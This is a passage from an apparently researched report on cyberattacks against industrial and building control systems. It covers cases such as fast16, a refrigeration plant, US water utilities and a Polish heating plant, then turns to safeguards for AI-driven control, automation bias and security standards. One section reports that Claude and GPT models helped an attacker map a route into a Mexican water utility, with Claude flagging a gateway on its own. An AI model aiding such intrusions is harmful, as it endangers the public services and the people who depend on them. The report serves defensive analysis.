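Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of deliberately false readings. The Hacker News (2026) says it aimed to destroy centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. The malware interfered with the machines while replaying recorded normal readings, the kind of attack analysed in the section on mathematical proofs. Its code is strong evidence of what it was built to do, but only records from the plant could settle how many centrifuges it destroyed or how long the false readings misled the staff.

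An older piece of malware, fast16, targeted engineering simulations instead of machinery. Its oldest parts date from about 2005, but the security company SentinelOne published the first analysis only in April 2026. Symantec's *Fast16* identifies two simulation programs that the malware altered. The changes took effect only in simulations of explosions, and two of the three mechanisms started when the simulated material reached a density that uranium reaches only inside an imploding nuclear weapon.

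Above that density, fast16 gradually reduced the calculated pressure. One version would have cut it to 1% of the true value at twice the threshold density. If the reduction was linear, a simulation that went 10% past the threshold would give a pressure about 10% too low. An engineer could easily blame an error of that size on the model.

Repeating the calculation on another computer might not have revealed the error. SentinelOne's researchers wrote that Fast16 spread through the local network so that it could produce "equivalent inaccurate calculations across an entire facility". Comparing classroom sensors with each other fails to reveal false readings for the same reason when the gateway is compromised.

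The code shows which results fast16 would change, but no public evidence links those changes to a failed experiment or a delayed weapon. Help Net Security states that engineers had no sign of anything wrong. Symantec says more cautiously that experts might have noticed inconsistencies and that their reaction "remains unclear". The attackers may have added support for an older version of the targeted software after a newer one, possibly because a suspicious user had gone back to the old version.

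Of these cases, Fast16 most resembles an attack on a digital twin's model, but the simulations it corrupted did not control equipment. In a closed-loop twin, the same kind of error could change a setpoint.

### Refrigeration, heating and ventilation

In May 2026, staff at an Israeli food producer noticed that its cold rooms and freezers were getting warmer. According to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, refrigeration engineers arrived and found that an intruder had changed the controllers' setpoints and safety limits, forced valves into the wrong position and locked the staff out of the central controller.

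The plant had two refrigeration systems. Engineers restored the older one the same night, because the intruder had changed only its settings. On the newer one, the intruder had also erased the record of which wire led to which sensor, valve or compressor, so engineers had to trace every wire before they could reprogram the controller.

The wrong valve positions let liquid carbon dioxide, the refrigerant, flow into compressors built for gas, which destroyed three of them. Pressure relief valves opened and released carbon dioxide into the atmosphere. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), the replacement compressors did not match the originals, so engineers had to rebuild much of the system, which took most of a week.

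The intruder could write to the control system, so they did not need to falsify sensor readings. The safety limits were stored in the controller the intruder had taken over, so they offered no independent protection. The relief valves still opened, but they protect against high pressure and could not keep liquid out of the compressors.

The link between the changed settings and the broken machinery is unusually clear, but all the evidence for it comes from Profero, the security company that handled the response. Accounts based on Profero's work also differ on whether this was one case or two. Cooling Post describes two systems at one plant, while Kaspersky describes the changed settings and the erased configuration as separate cases.

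Food shops have similar equipment. CTech quotes an employee of the security company Claroty about a supermarket where all the produce defrosted because the refrigeration system was compromised. In November 2026, Cooling Post reported a second cyberattack on fridges and freezers in supermarkets across Europe.

Palo Alto Networks links malware called FrostyGoop to a two-day outage of a heating network in Ukraine, which affected more than 600 apartment buildings while temperatures were below freezing.

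The incident most similar to the ventilation experiments is an August 2026 ransomware attack on the Health Sciences Centre in Winnipeg, Manitoba's largest hospital. The Canadian broadcaster CKOM reports that the attack affected heating, ventilation, cooling and door access. Paubox (2026), a company that sells email security to healthcare providers, adds that staff switched to local monitoring and manual workarounds. Clinical services continued, and the health authority had found no sign of harm to patients.

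That is reassuring about patients, but it does not show whether ventilation changed, particularly in isolation rooms. The hospital would need its own records of airflow and room pressure to find out. How the attackers got in was also still unconfirmed.

### Altered controllers and disabled alarms

In April 2026, seven US agencies warned that a group linked to Iran was interfering with industrial controllers that owners had left exposed to the internet. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which the agencies updated on 22 July, covers government facilities, water systems and energy companies.

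At one site, the attackers kept the program that ran the equipment but added instructions that overrode its safe operating limits. The equipment could therefore appear to run normally until it needed one of those limits. The agencies also found that attackers had altered operator displays and disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so systems could become unsafe without alerting anyone. An accidental alarm failure caused the same problem for FirstEnergy's operators in 2003.

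The agencies learned much of this by working with victims, so the evidence for altered programs and displays is strong. The public evidence for physical effects is weaker. The agencies do not describe a particular machine reaching an unsafe state or an operator making a bad decision because of a false display. In their summary, they link the campaign to operational disruption and financial loss, but in the main text they report these in only "a few cases".

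### Water utilities and power plants

Between 26 and 28 July 2026, days after that update, several towns in Minnesota had problems at their water plants. NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) reports that an operator in Braham, a town of about 1,700 people, found that a treatment plant's pump had stopped. The town drew water from a storage tank and asked residents to use less. Workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow within a couple of hours.

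Utilities in other states had similar trouble. Engadget's *Cyberattacks hit water facilities in seven states across the US* (2026) reports, citing an FBI notice, that attackers changed controllers' passwords and network addresses, which stopped utilities from monitoring or controlling their equipment. Victims reported flooding and low pressure, and the FBI warned that low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes.

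These were mainly availability failures, because the utilities lost access to their controllers. Lost access alone may not explain why a pump stopped, since a local controller can often keep it running without a connection to the operator's screen. The attackers may also have changed the controller's program, or the pump may have depended on a signal that no longer arrived. Investigators would need the controller's program and logs to tell which.

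*Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that some utilities told residents to boil their water. This was a precaution and does not show that the water was contaminated. NPR concludes that the hackers failed to compromise the water supply.

The number of victims is unclear. Engadget's headline gives seven states and its text gives seven utilities, but the article also reports that attackers got into more than 30 municipal water facilities in Minnesota alone. NPR reports at least seven states, a figure the FBI confirmed.

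Help Net Security reports that attackers took a gas-turbine power plant in the UK offline for four days. The plant's name, the first failure and the reason the turbine stopped are not public, so engineers cannot tell which safeguard failed. The four days might reflect damaged equipment or a careful check before restarting.

A Polish case is better documented. In *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, describes an attack on the control systems of a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The attack shut down a steam turbine and the plant's process water treatment system, interrupting the combined production of heat and electricity. The operators responded quickly and kept the disruption short.

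### Attempts that failed

ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, contains settings meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure. It first checks whether it is on a computer in Israel. According to Kaspersky's account of research by the security company Darktrace, this check contains an error, so the malware deletes itself instead of attacking.

Security companies disagree about how dangerous the malware would be without the error in its location check. Darktrace thinks a working version could cause significant damage. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report* finds no working code for sending the harmful changes to industrial controllers. In the version researchers obtained, the function for raising chlorine only adds text to a configuration file. Correcting the location check would therefore not be enough to make the malware work against a plant,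 although a developer could build on it. DomainTools also asks in the report's title whether the malware was partly psychological warfare.

The attempt on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, got further into a real network. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, WaterWorld's summary of an investigation by the security company Dragos, reports that Claude identified a gateway on the utility's office network as a possible route to the water equipment without the attacker pointing it out.

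The attacker then tried to guess passwords for the gateway, and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control system. The AI models helped the attacker find a target, but good passwords were enough to protect it. In later laboratory tests (see the section on threat models), AI attackers got much further, so the failure in Monterrey is not a reliable guide to what current models can do.

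### The role of AI in these cases

None of these accounts identifies an AI system run by the operator as a cause of the physical damage or disruption. MISO's grid model used equations that engineers had written, and people decided what to do with its results. The simulations that fast16 corrupted also calculated physical effects from equations. In Monterrey, the attacker used AI. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed the attacks on US water utilities or the UK power plant to AI, but this refers to the attackers' tools, not the victims' systems.

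Some victims may have used AI without anyone reporting it. In the SANS survey, many organisations did not know whether their own AI could send commands to equipment, so an investigator might not think to check.

These incidents happened in power, water, heating, refrigeration and hospital systems, so they are only indirect evidence about traffic signals and deployed digital twins. They cannot be used to estimate how often either is attacked. They are most relevant to the parts that all these systems share, such as a controller that accepts a false setpoint or an alarm that stops without warning.

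### Why the public record is incomplete

Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells protection for industrial systems, counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. The count includes only attacks that somebody noticed and disclosed, and it depends on whether an attack on many sites counts once or once per site. The Minnesota campaign would equal more than half of Waterfall's 2025 total if all of the more than 30 facilities had suffered physical effects and each counted separately.

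Publication can also take months. CERT Polska (2026) released its analysis of the heating plant in August, more than seven months after the attack, which stopped a turbine. An earlier report covered the same day's attacks on 30 wind and solar installations and a larger heating plant. It left out the smaller plant because the team's investigation there took more than three months.

The public is most likely to hear about attacks that stop a service. Residents notice when their taps run dry, but few would suspect an attack if a classroom became stuffy or a traffic light added ten seconds to their journey. Staff may not recognise an incident either if a false reading stays within normal limits. The small number of public cases involving false sensor data is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

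**Who is to blame** is often less certain than headlines suggest. Seven US agencies jointly assessed that the attackers in the controller campaign were linked to Iran. Officials also suspected Iran in the July water attacks, but this was still only a suspicion on 20 August, according to Jones (2026) in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*. Profero attributes the refrigeration attack to an Iranian state-directed group. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports evidence that the United States may have developed fast16. An exposed controller needs the same repairs whoever attacked it, so owners can make them before the attacker is identified.

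**Security companies** provide much of this evidence because victims hire them and give them access to the affected equipment. They also benefit when customers take the threat seriously. Their technical findings are most convincing when another team has examined the same evidence, as Symantec did with fast16's code. The refrigeration case has several published accounts, but they all rely on Profero. An independent engineer could check Profero's explanation against the controller's saved settings, the maintenance invoices and the broken compressors.

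## Limits, fallbacks and human approval

Some false readings will get past any detector, so owners also put safeguards between the software's decisions and the equipment. A minimum airflow limit, for example, blocks a command that would set the airflow too low, whether the command results from an intruder, a broken sensor or a mistake in the model.

### One ventilation command

With 30 people inside, the earlier classroom needs 300 litres of outdoor air per second to keep carbon dioxide at 920 ppm. A digital twin in a vendor's cloud sends the room a new airflow setpoint every five minutes. The table shows how a set of barriers with illustrative settings handles three bad commands. An intruder forges the first, and the other two result from a sensor that reads too low during lessons.

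| Barrier | Example rule | Forged command: 50 L/s | Sensor 300 ppm low: 187.5 L/s | Sensor 150 ppm low: 231 L/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check on readings | Under 5 minutes old, 350 to 5,000 ppm | Does not apply | Passes | Passes |
| Absolute limits | 150 to 400 L/s | Becomes 150 L/s | Passes | Passes |
| Rate limit | Airflow falls by at most 20 L/s every 5 minutes | Takes 40 minutes | Takes 30 minutes | Takes 20 minutes |
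| Interlock | A second sensor opens the damper at 1,100 ppm | Acts | Acts | Does not act |
| Fallback state | Fixed 300 L/s once the interlock acts or data stops | Starts | Starts | Does not start |

The last command gets through every barrier. It leaves the room at 1,070 ppm, which is stuffier than intended but below the level at which the interlock acts. In all of these cases, the barriers limit the harm the false reading can do, but they don't identify it as false.

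One-way data export would come before all of these barriers. CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfers and "audited staging buffers", intermediate stores that let staff check what leaves the control network. With one-way export, no command from the cloud can reach the damper. An owner who wants closed-loop control needs a return path but can restrict it, for example by accepting airflow setpoints for named rooms and refusing new programs or changes to the limits.

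A check on the age of data depends on which device supplies the timestamp. If a gateway keeps repeating a sensor's last reading with the sensor's original timestamp, the check will detect the problem after five minutes. If the gateway adds a new timestamp each time, the old reading will always pass the check.

An absolute limit is a compromise between air quality and energy savings. At the minimum of 150 litres per second, carbon dioxide in a full classroom would still reach 1,420 ppm. A minimum of 300 would prevent that, but the system would then ventilate an almost empty room as much as a full one, and the owner would lose most of those savings. A minimum that follows the timetable, such as 10 litres per second for each pupil on the register, would work better, as long as an intruder can't also edit the register.

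The rate limit only delays the drop in airflow. After half an hour, the airflow will still have fallen to 187.5 litres per second unless someone has noticed or another barrier has acted. Here the limit applies only to reductions, because limiting increases would delay the return of fresh air.

The interlock works because it has its own sensor and its own connection to the damper. If it used the room's main sensor, it would receive a reading of 920 ppm and do nothing. An open damper is usually the safe position when carbon dioxide is high, but not when there is wildfire smoke outside.

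A fallback state is a simpler, pre-tested way of running equipment when its data or software cannot be trusted. CISA and its partners recommend returning to traditional automation or manual control. Traditional automation would not help this classroom if it used the same sensor, because a simple local rule with the same target would also settle at 187.5 litres per second. A fixed airflow during school hours uses more energy but needs no carbon dioxide reading.

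### The traffic conflict monitor

The conflict monitor in a traffic signal cabinet is an interlock that checks only for conflicting green lights. Ghena and colleagues describe a circuit board on which physical wire links record which movements may have a green light together. If the controller gives green lights to two movements that aren't linked, the monitor overrides it and makes the lights flash. At the Michigan junction the researchers tested, the main road gets flashing yellow and the side road flashing red.

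An intruder on the network cannot edit the list of safe combinations because it is in the wiring. Someone who opens the cabinet could remove the monitor, so the protection also depends on the cabinet's lock.

The monitor cannot prevent congestion. The fake queues in the Cologne simulation led only to permitted combinations of green lights, so a monitor would not have intervened.

An intruder can also trip monitors on purpose, and each tripped monitor then needs a visit from a technician. If an intruder trips 40 monitors and each visit takes half an hour, including the drive, a city's two technicians would need ten hours to restore every signal. The intruder could trip the first monitors again in that time, so the technicians have to cut off the intruder's access before they start.

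A remote reset would save a trip to the site, but an intruder could also use it to reset a monitor after a genuine fault without anyone checking the lamps. Requiring a visit is reasonable for a device that guards against collisions, but it means a city needs other ways to stop forged commands before they reach the monitor, such as a controller that rejects timing changes from unknown accounts.

### Google's data-centre cooling

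*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes one of the earliest documented designs for closed-loop AI control of cooling, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible commands would affect energy use and temperature. The software discards commands whose predictions are too uncertain, checks the rest against limits set by the data centre's operators, and sends the best one to the site.

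The local control system then checks the command against its own limits before carrying it out. This second check matters most for security, because an intruder who took over the cloud software could switch off the first. If the AI breaks a safety limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. Operators can also return the site to its ordinary rules at any time.

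Google gave its cooling AI a narrower operating range than the equipment could handle, accepting smaller energy savings for the sake of safety. The system still cut the energy needed for cooling by about 30% on average. Gamble and Gao do not report any tests with false sensor data, so the savings are not evidence that the safeguards would stop an attacker.

### Tests in two commercial buildings

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) give far more detail about the limits on a later, similar controller in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it for three months at a university's cooling plant and three months in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic, alternating daily between the AI and the existing rule-based controller. The AI cut energy use by 9% at the university and 13% in the other building.

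The AI's commands had to stay within 59 limits. For example, it could set a chiller's water temperature only between 40°F and 52°F, and could not switch chillers on and off more than once every two hours. Software can enforce such limits exactly, because it chooses the commands. Another 24 limits applied to sensor readings, such as the temperature of the water leaving the plant. The software could only predict whether a command would break one of these limits, and both the AI and the old controller sometimes broke them.

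A command can be within its permitted range and still depend on a faulty sensor. In one case, the water in a shared pipe had to stay at or below 45°F, but a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor in the pipe. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced 45°F in the pipe. This saved energy, and Luo and colleagues present it as a useful discovery. But if a technician then corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint would produce water at 47°F, above the pipe's limit but well inside the chiller's permitted range. The AI would keep making this mistake until it learned the new relationship.

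The project also found missing readings, stuck sensors and sudden jumps in the data, none caused by an attacker. The software filled short gaps with a recent reading. If the AI broke a limit by too much, or found no command that met all the limits, the plant automatically returned to its old rules. A person then had to flip a switch before the AI could take over again.

With that fallback, an attacker who repeatedly forced the AI to give up control would only eliminate the plant's 9% or 13% saving, and the building would stay cool. A tripped conflict monitor is much more disruptive because flashing lights are a poor substitute for a working signal. Owners can make this kind of attack less useful by choosing a fallback that they could tolerate for weeks.

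### Recent designs and field tests

Field evidence is still limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work in the two commercial buildings as live experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports only 43 days of earlier published tests of reinforcement learning in homes.

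A learned controller adjusted a heat pump's thermostat setpoint for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. It saved about 21% of the heating energy, with a wide margin of error (3% to 38%). The occupants reported discomfort three times, including once soon after installation, while the controller was still adapting to the house. A new controller may therefore need tighter limits in its first weeks than later.

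Mulayim and colleagues also cite tests in a commercial building where controllers often failed because of communication errors between programs, and less often because of the control method. Owners can expect to use the fallback for lost connections regularly, so they will have many chances to see whether it works.

Designers can enforce a temperature limit by subtracting points during training whenever a learned controller overheats a room, or by correcting its commands before they reach the equipment. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, cites a study in which a controller using the second approach had far fewer temperature violations. That controller had also first learned to imitate an existing one, which may explain part of the improvement.

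Some newer designs test each command in a digital twin first. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for data centres in which several learned controllers propose commands. The twin simulates the results and moves any unsafe command to the nearest safe value. An expert can then approve the command, change it or choose a more cautious controller.

In a test on a digital twin of a real data centre, the best controller cut energy use by 4.09% and kept temperature and humidity within limits throughout. The controllers had also trained in the twin, so any error in it could have affected both the training and the test.

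Testing a command on the twin in advance catches bad decisions by the controller, but a twin that receives false readings can still approve a harmful command. In the classroom example, the twin infers 19 people instead of 30, so it predicts about 920 ppm of CO2 at 187.5 litres per second and the command passes the test.

*LC-Opt* (2025), which covers liquid cooling in data centres, proposes a more gradual route to live control. After simulations and tests with real hardware, the controller runs in "shadow mode", where it receives live readings but the system logs its commands instead of carrying them out. Operators can compare these commands with what the existing controller did. Shadow mode would also show how often the new controller would have hit each limit, but not how the equipment would have responded.

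### Why human approval is hard to sustain

Human approval is meant to catch commands that are within the limits but wrong. CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active AI control without a person in the loop. They argue that operators understand the context, can correct the software's errors and stay in practice for emergencies. They also warn that operators who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills they need when the AI fails. This matters because most of the security chiefs in the SANS survey were counting on manual control.

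The first difficulty with human approval is time. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If an operator spends one minute on each, approval takes almost five hours a day for a single plant. The university's cooling plant could receive up to 12 new settings in each decision. The Cologne traffic controller acts every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day at one junction.

Before its closed-loop system, Google used software that only recommended actions, which staff then carried out. According to Gamble and Gao, the operators said this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the savings without doing the work by hand. The closed-loop system removed human approval as a safeguard.

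### Experiments on automation bias

Even with enough time, people often accept wrong advice from software, a tendency researchers call automation bias. It can lead to errors of omission, where an operator misses a problem because the software raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where an operator follows a wrong recommendation.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment similar to the ventilation example. In it, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft cabin, where an automatic system controlled oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure and temperature. Software raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. The students could check every diagnosis by clicking on the relevant readings, and the researchers warned all of them that the software might fail.

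During training, half the students also experienced two faults that the software missed. In the main test, the software handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% did not notice the tenth fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. Each group had only about ten people, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. When the software missed another fault later, both groups did about equally well, so one real failure had prepared the first group better than the warning had.

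The last fault came with a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Training on missed alarms made no difference here. Students who spotted the error had typically checked 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who did not. But about a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong.

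Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe this as "looking-but-not-seeing". They tested 56 students on a similar task with three kinds of software. One only diagnosed faults, another also recommended actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student confirmed them, as with an "accept" button. Automation bias appeared with all three. Students who had used the third kind also had trouble returning to manual control.

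These results may overstate the problem for experienced staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts doing tasks from their own work, and the evidence for bias was much weaker in studies of that kind. Many of the others used paid online participants who had little reason to check carefully. But experts can still be biased. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites research in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

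The rate also depends on the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, and found rates of only 3.9% in one group and 9.0% in the other. Participants gave their own answer first, then decided whether to change it after seeing the AI's advice. This order may have kept the rates low, but the task was too different from running a plant for the comparison to prove it. A control room could try the same order by asking operators what airflow they expect before showing them the recommendation.

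The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, so rejecting a command should be as easy as accepting it. In a control-room simulator described in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), the AI gives operators the exact value to enter by hand. Working out a different value takes more effort than copying the AI's.

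### When the display is wrong too

In the cabin experiment, a careful student could find the false diagnosis because the readings were true. That is no longer possible when an attacker falsifies the sensor. The classroom operator sees a reading of 920 ppm and a recommended airflow that fits it, so nothing on the screen would reveal a problem, however carefully the operator checked.

There is little direct evidence on how operators respond to deliberately falsified displays. In the closest experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe, pilots used software that reported where ice had formed on the aircraft. Accurate reports improved their decisions, but inaccurate ones made them perform worse than pilots without the software. Pilots often followed the software even though they could feel the aircraft moving in a way that contradicted it. The effect was stronger when the software also recommended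 what to do.

In 2003, US operators of the Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, the operators had noticed that some displays were wrong but still followed the system's automatic classification of threats. Knowing that the system was unreliable did not help them identify which outputs to reject.

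An operator who approves commands therefore needs information that does not come through the same sensors and gateway. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output with other instruments and their own senses. People cannot smell carbon dioxide, so in the classroom this would mean using a handheld meter or checking against the register.

Nobody can carefully check a system's commands every five minutes. Local limits and interlocks can handle routine commands, leaving people to review the rare changes that weaken those protections, such as a lower minimum airflow, a higher interlock threshold or a new account with permission to write to the controller. If a building has three such changes a month, an engineer can spend an hour on each and visit the room with a meter before approving it.

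## Standards, official guidance and law

Some official documents on the security of control systems are laws, some become binding when a buyer writes them into a contract, and many are only advice. Most give detailed rules for accounts, networks and messages, but few deal with whether a sensor's reading is true.

### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

The most relevant document is the guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025. It is written for owners of critical infrastructure who use machine learning, language models or AI agents, though the agencies say it may also suit older rule-based automation. According to its disclaimer, the guidance imposes no requirements and any action taken under it is voluntary.

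The first of the guidance's four principles, "Understand AI", is that owners should learn how AI can fail, check that the supplier designed the system securely, and train staff to question its output. It also states that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, but leaves open whether they may change comfort settings. In a classroom, the difference between a comfort setting and a safety decision is small, because airflow affects both comfort and the risk of infection.

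Under the second principle, owners should consider whether they need AI at all. In the agencies' example, a company wants to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and sets targets in advance, such as 25% less downtime. A school could apply this principle by comparing a learned ventilation controller with a fixed carbon dioxide rule or a timetable. If the timetable saves nearly as much energy, the school can use it and avoid the extra risk.

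Owners should also ask suppliers where the model runs, whether it works without a constant internet connection, and whether staff can switch the AI features off. These questions are relevant because the agencies prefer to export data without giving anyone persistent access back in. A cloud gateway that also receives setpoints would not meet that preference, even behind a firewall that blocks all incoming connections. Running the optimiser on site avoids this problem.

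Under the third principle, on governance, owners should test AI on a separate system first, then on realistic equipment, and only then on the live plant. They should also decide in advance how poor the AI's results must be before the equipment returns to non-AI control.

The fourth principle covers oversight and safe failure. Owners should log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity not shared with any person or ordinary program, so that an investigator could tell whether the optimiser or a technician's account closed a damper. Where AI actively changes control logic, the agencies advise caution and suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or points at which a person must step in. Of these measures, only alternative sensors could reveal a false reading that looks plausible.

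The advice rests on expert judgement, and the agencies do not report tests of how well it works. Contributors included the oil company BP and several companies that sell security products. Both worked examples are about forecasting maintenance, and the one on monitoring describes software that can only read plant data. The advice warns owners whose software sends commands to equipment, such as a new setting for a damper every five minutes, but gives no worked example of such a system.

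CISA and its partners acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing. They point owners to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* is also voluntary. ETSI first issued it as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later as a European standard, EN 304 223. Its 13 principles range from threat analysis during design to the disposal of old models. Under these principles, developers and operators should give an AI system only the permissions it needs, check its inputs, and monitor its logs for drift or signs of poisoned data. These rules could stop a ventilation optimiser from changing its own safety limits, but they do not specify what airflow a room should get when the optimiser fails.

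### IEC 62443 in a ventilation system

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, with separate parts for owners, installers and manufacturers. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires it.

The owner first divides the system into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs. The connections between zones are called conduits. A school might put its room sensors and damper controllers in one zone, the building's server and operator screen in another, and the vendor's cloud software in a third. The conduit between the server and the cloud would carry only readings to the cloud and airflow setpoints back. The interlock that opens the damper at 1,100 ppm belongs in its own zone, with no conduit from the cloud.

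The owner then chooses a target security level for each zone and conduit. The levels describe the attacker that the defences should withstand.

| Level | Type of attacker | Example in the school |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone who causes harm by accident or casual misuse | A technician plugs a laptop into the wrong network |
| 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods, few resources and general skills | Someone tries a contractor's stolen password |
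| 3 | An attacker with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of control systems | An intruder who understands ventilation alters readings and setpoints together |
| 4 | As level 3, but with extensive resources and strong motivation | A state-backed group prepares for months |

A product may be capable of a higher security level than the installation achieves. A gateway with the features for level 3, for example, will not provide that protection if the installer leaves the factory password in place.

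Levels 2 and 3 differ partly in how much the attacker knows about control systems. In the Booz Allen test described earlier, AI models worked out how to act on industrial equipment without engineering documents. An owner who chose level 2 because few local criminals understand ventilation systems should reconsider.

Part 3-3 of the series has two requirements that apply directly to live control. The system must validate the syntax and content of inputs that affect its actions, and it must be able to set outputs to a predetermined state if an attack prevents normal operation. The input check would reject a carbon dioxide reading of −50 ppm but accept a reading of 920 ppm when the true level is 1,220 ppm. The second requirement means the owner must choose a safe damper position, but the equipment will not move to it unless something detects the attack.

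These requirements and levels come from expert consensus. An owner cannot use them to work out how much less often attacks succeed at level 3 than at level 2.

### NIST's guidance on digital twins and OT

NIST published IR 8356, the digital twin report by Voas and colleagues, in February 2025. It is a discussion document for standards bodies and developers, with no binding requirements and no test data. It lists 14 issues that affect whether a digital twin can be trusted. To stop errors spreading between linked twins, it suggests checking each twin's output before another accepts it. For example, a campus energy twin could reject an estimate of 75 people from the twin of a classroom with 30 seats.

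Voas and colleagues also suggest building more than one twin of the same object independently and comparing the results. This could expose a mistake in one model, but if all the twins receive the same false reading, they may all produce the same wrong result.

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, SP 800-82, covers building automation and transport systems. The latest final version is Revision 3 (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). NIST announced a public draft of Revision 4 on 21 September 2026, in a bulletin also titled *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), with comments open until 30 November. The draft expands the introduction to building automation and the guidelines on asset management and network monitoring. The bulletin's list of changes does not mention digital twins or false sensor readings.

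Neither revision by itself requires a city or private owner to act. NIST is also developing security profiles for building systems, which could give owners, designers and manufacturers more specific guidance.

### Zero trust and the limits of US directives

CISA and four other US departments and agencies published *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* on 29 April 2026. Under zero trust, a user or device is not given access merely because it is already inside the network. The guide is for US government organisations, though any owner of operational technology can use it.

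Several of its recommendations limit automated commands. Owners can set read and write permissions for individual data points, so a ventilation optimiser could read every room's temperature but write only to certain airflow setpoints. Vendors should get access only when they need it and for a limited time. Each zone should be able to keep running without outside networks, so the fans would still run if the cloud connection failed. Engineers, operators and safety staff should review changes to the control system before anyone makes them.

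CISA and its partners describe two approaches to monitoring. One learns what is normal from past data, and the other checks behaviour against a list of valid states written by people who know the plant. If an attacker had been fully closing a damper during lessons for months, the first approach might have learned to treat that as normal. The second would still flag it, provided the measurement of the damper's position was trustworthy.

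The guide explains the threat with real attacks, including malware built for industrial systems. It does not measure how much each recommendation reduces the risk.

In October 2026, the US National Security Agency issued similar guidance, mainly for defence and national security systems. Its announcement gave no deadline, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*.

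CISA can issue binding directives to certain federal civilian agencies, but not to cities or private building owners. The Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, argues that no such directive sets minimum practices even for federal operational technology (OT). Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security* reports that agencies rely on OT in more than 8,000 government-managed buildings. Federal agencies had to list their networked OT and similar devices by September 2024, but only seven of 22 had fully complied when government auditors reported in September 2026.

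### Secure messages between building devices

ASHRAE, which publishes the BACnet protocol, added a protected version called BACnet Secure Connect in 2019. Each device proves its identity with a digital certificate, and connections use the same kind of encryption as secure websites. An intruder without a valid certificate cannot simply join the network and send a damper command.

Secure Connect is optional unless a contract or local rule requires it. Messages usually pass through a central hub, and each connection to the hub is encrypted separately, so someone who controls the hub could alter a reading before passing it on. Secure Connect also does not protect the serial cables that often link older sensors to a router. Its certificates identify devices but do not limit which setpoints each device may change.

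CISA and its partners report that owners often disable secure versions of OT protocols to simplify installation or keep old equipment working. If an owner cannot use the secure versions, the agencies recommend sending the old protocol through an encrypted tunnel, which protects messages only between its two ends.

A separate CISA report, based on interviews with operators in sectors including water, energy and transport, explains why owners avoid secure protocols. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* (2026) reports that upgrading a component can cost as much as the original, and that many operators confuse signing with encryption, which hides a message's contents.

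For a damper command, signing matters more than encryption. It also carries less operational risk, because messages that are signed but not encrypted stay readable and need not stop when a certificate expires. With Secure Connect, an expired certificate can prevent a device from reconnecting. Guarding against false commands can therefore cause missing ones, so the owner needs a fallback state for the damper when no command arrives.

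### Traffic-controller standards

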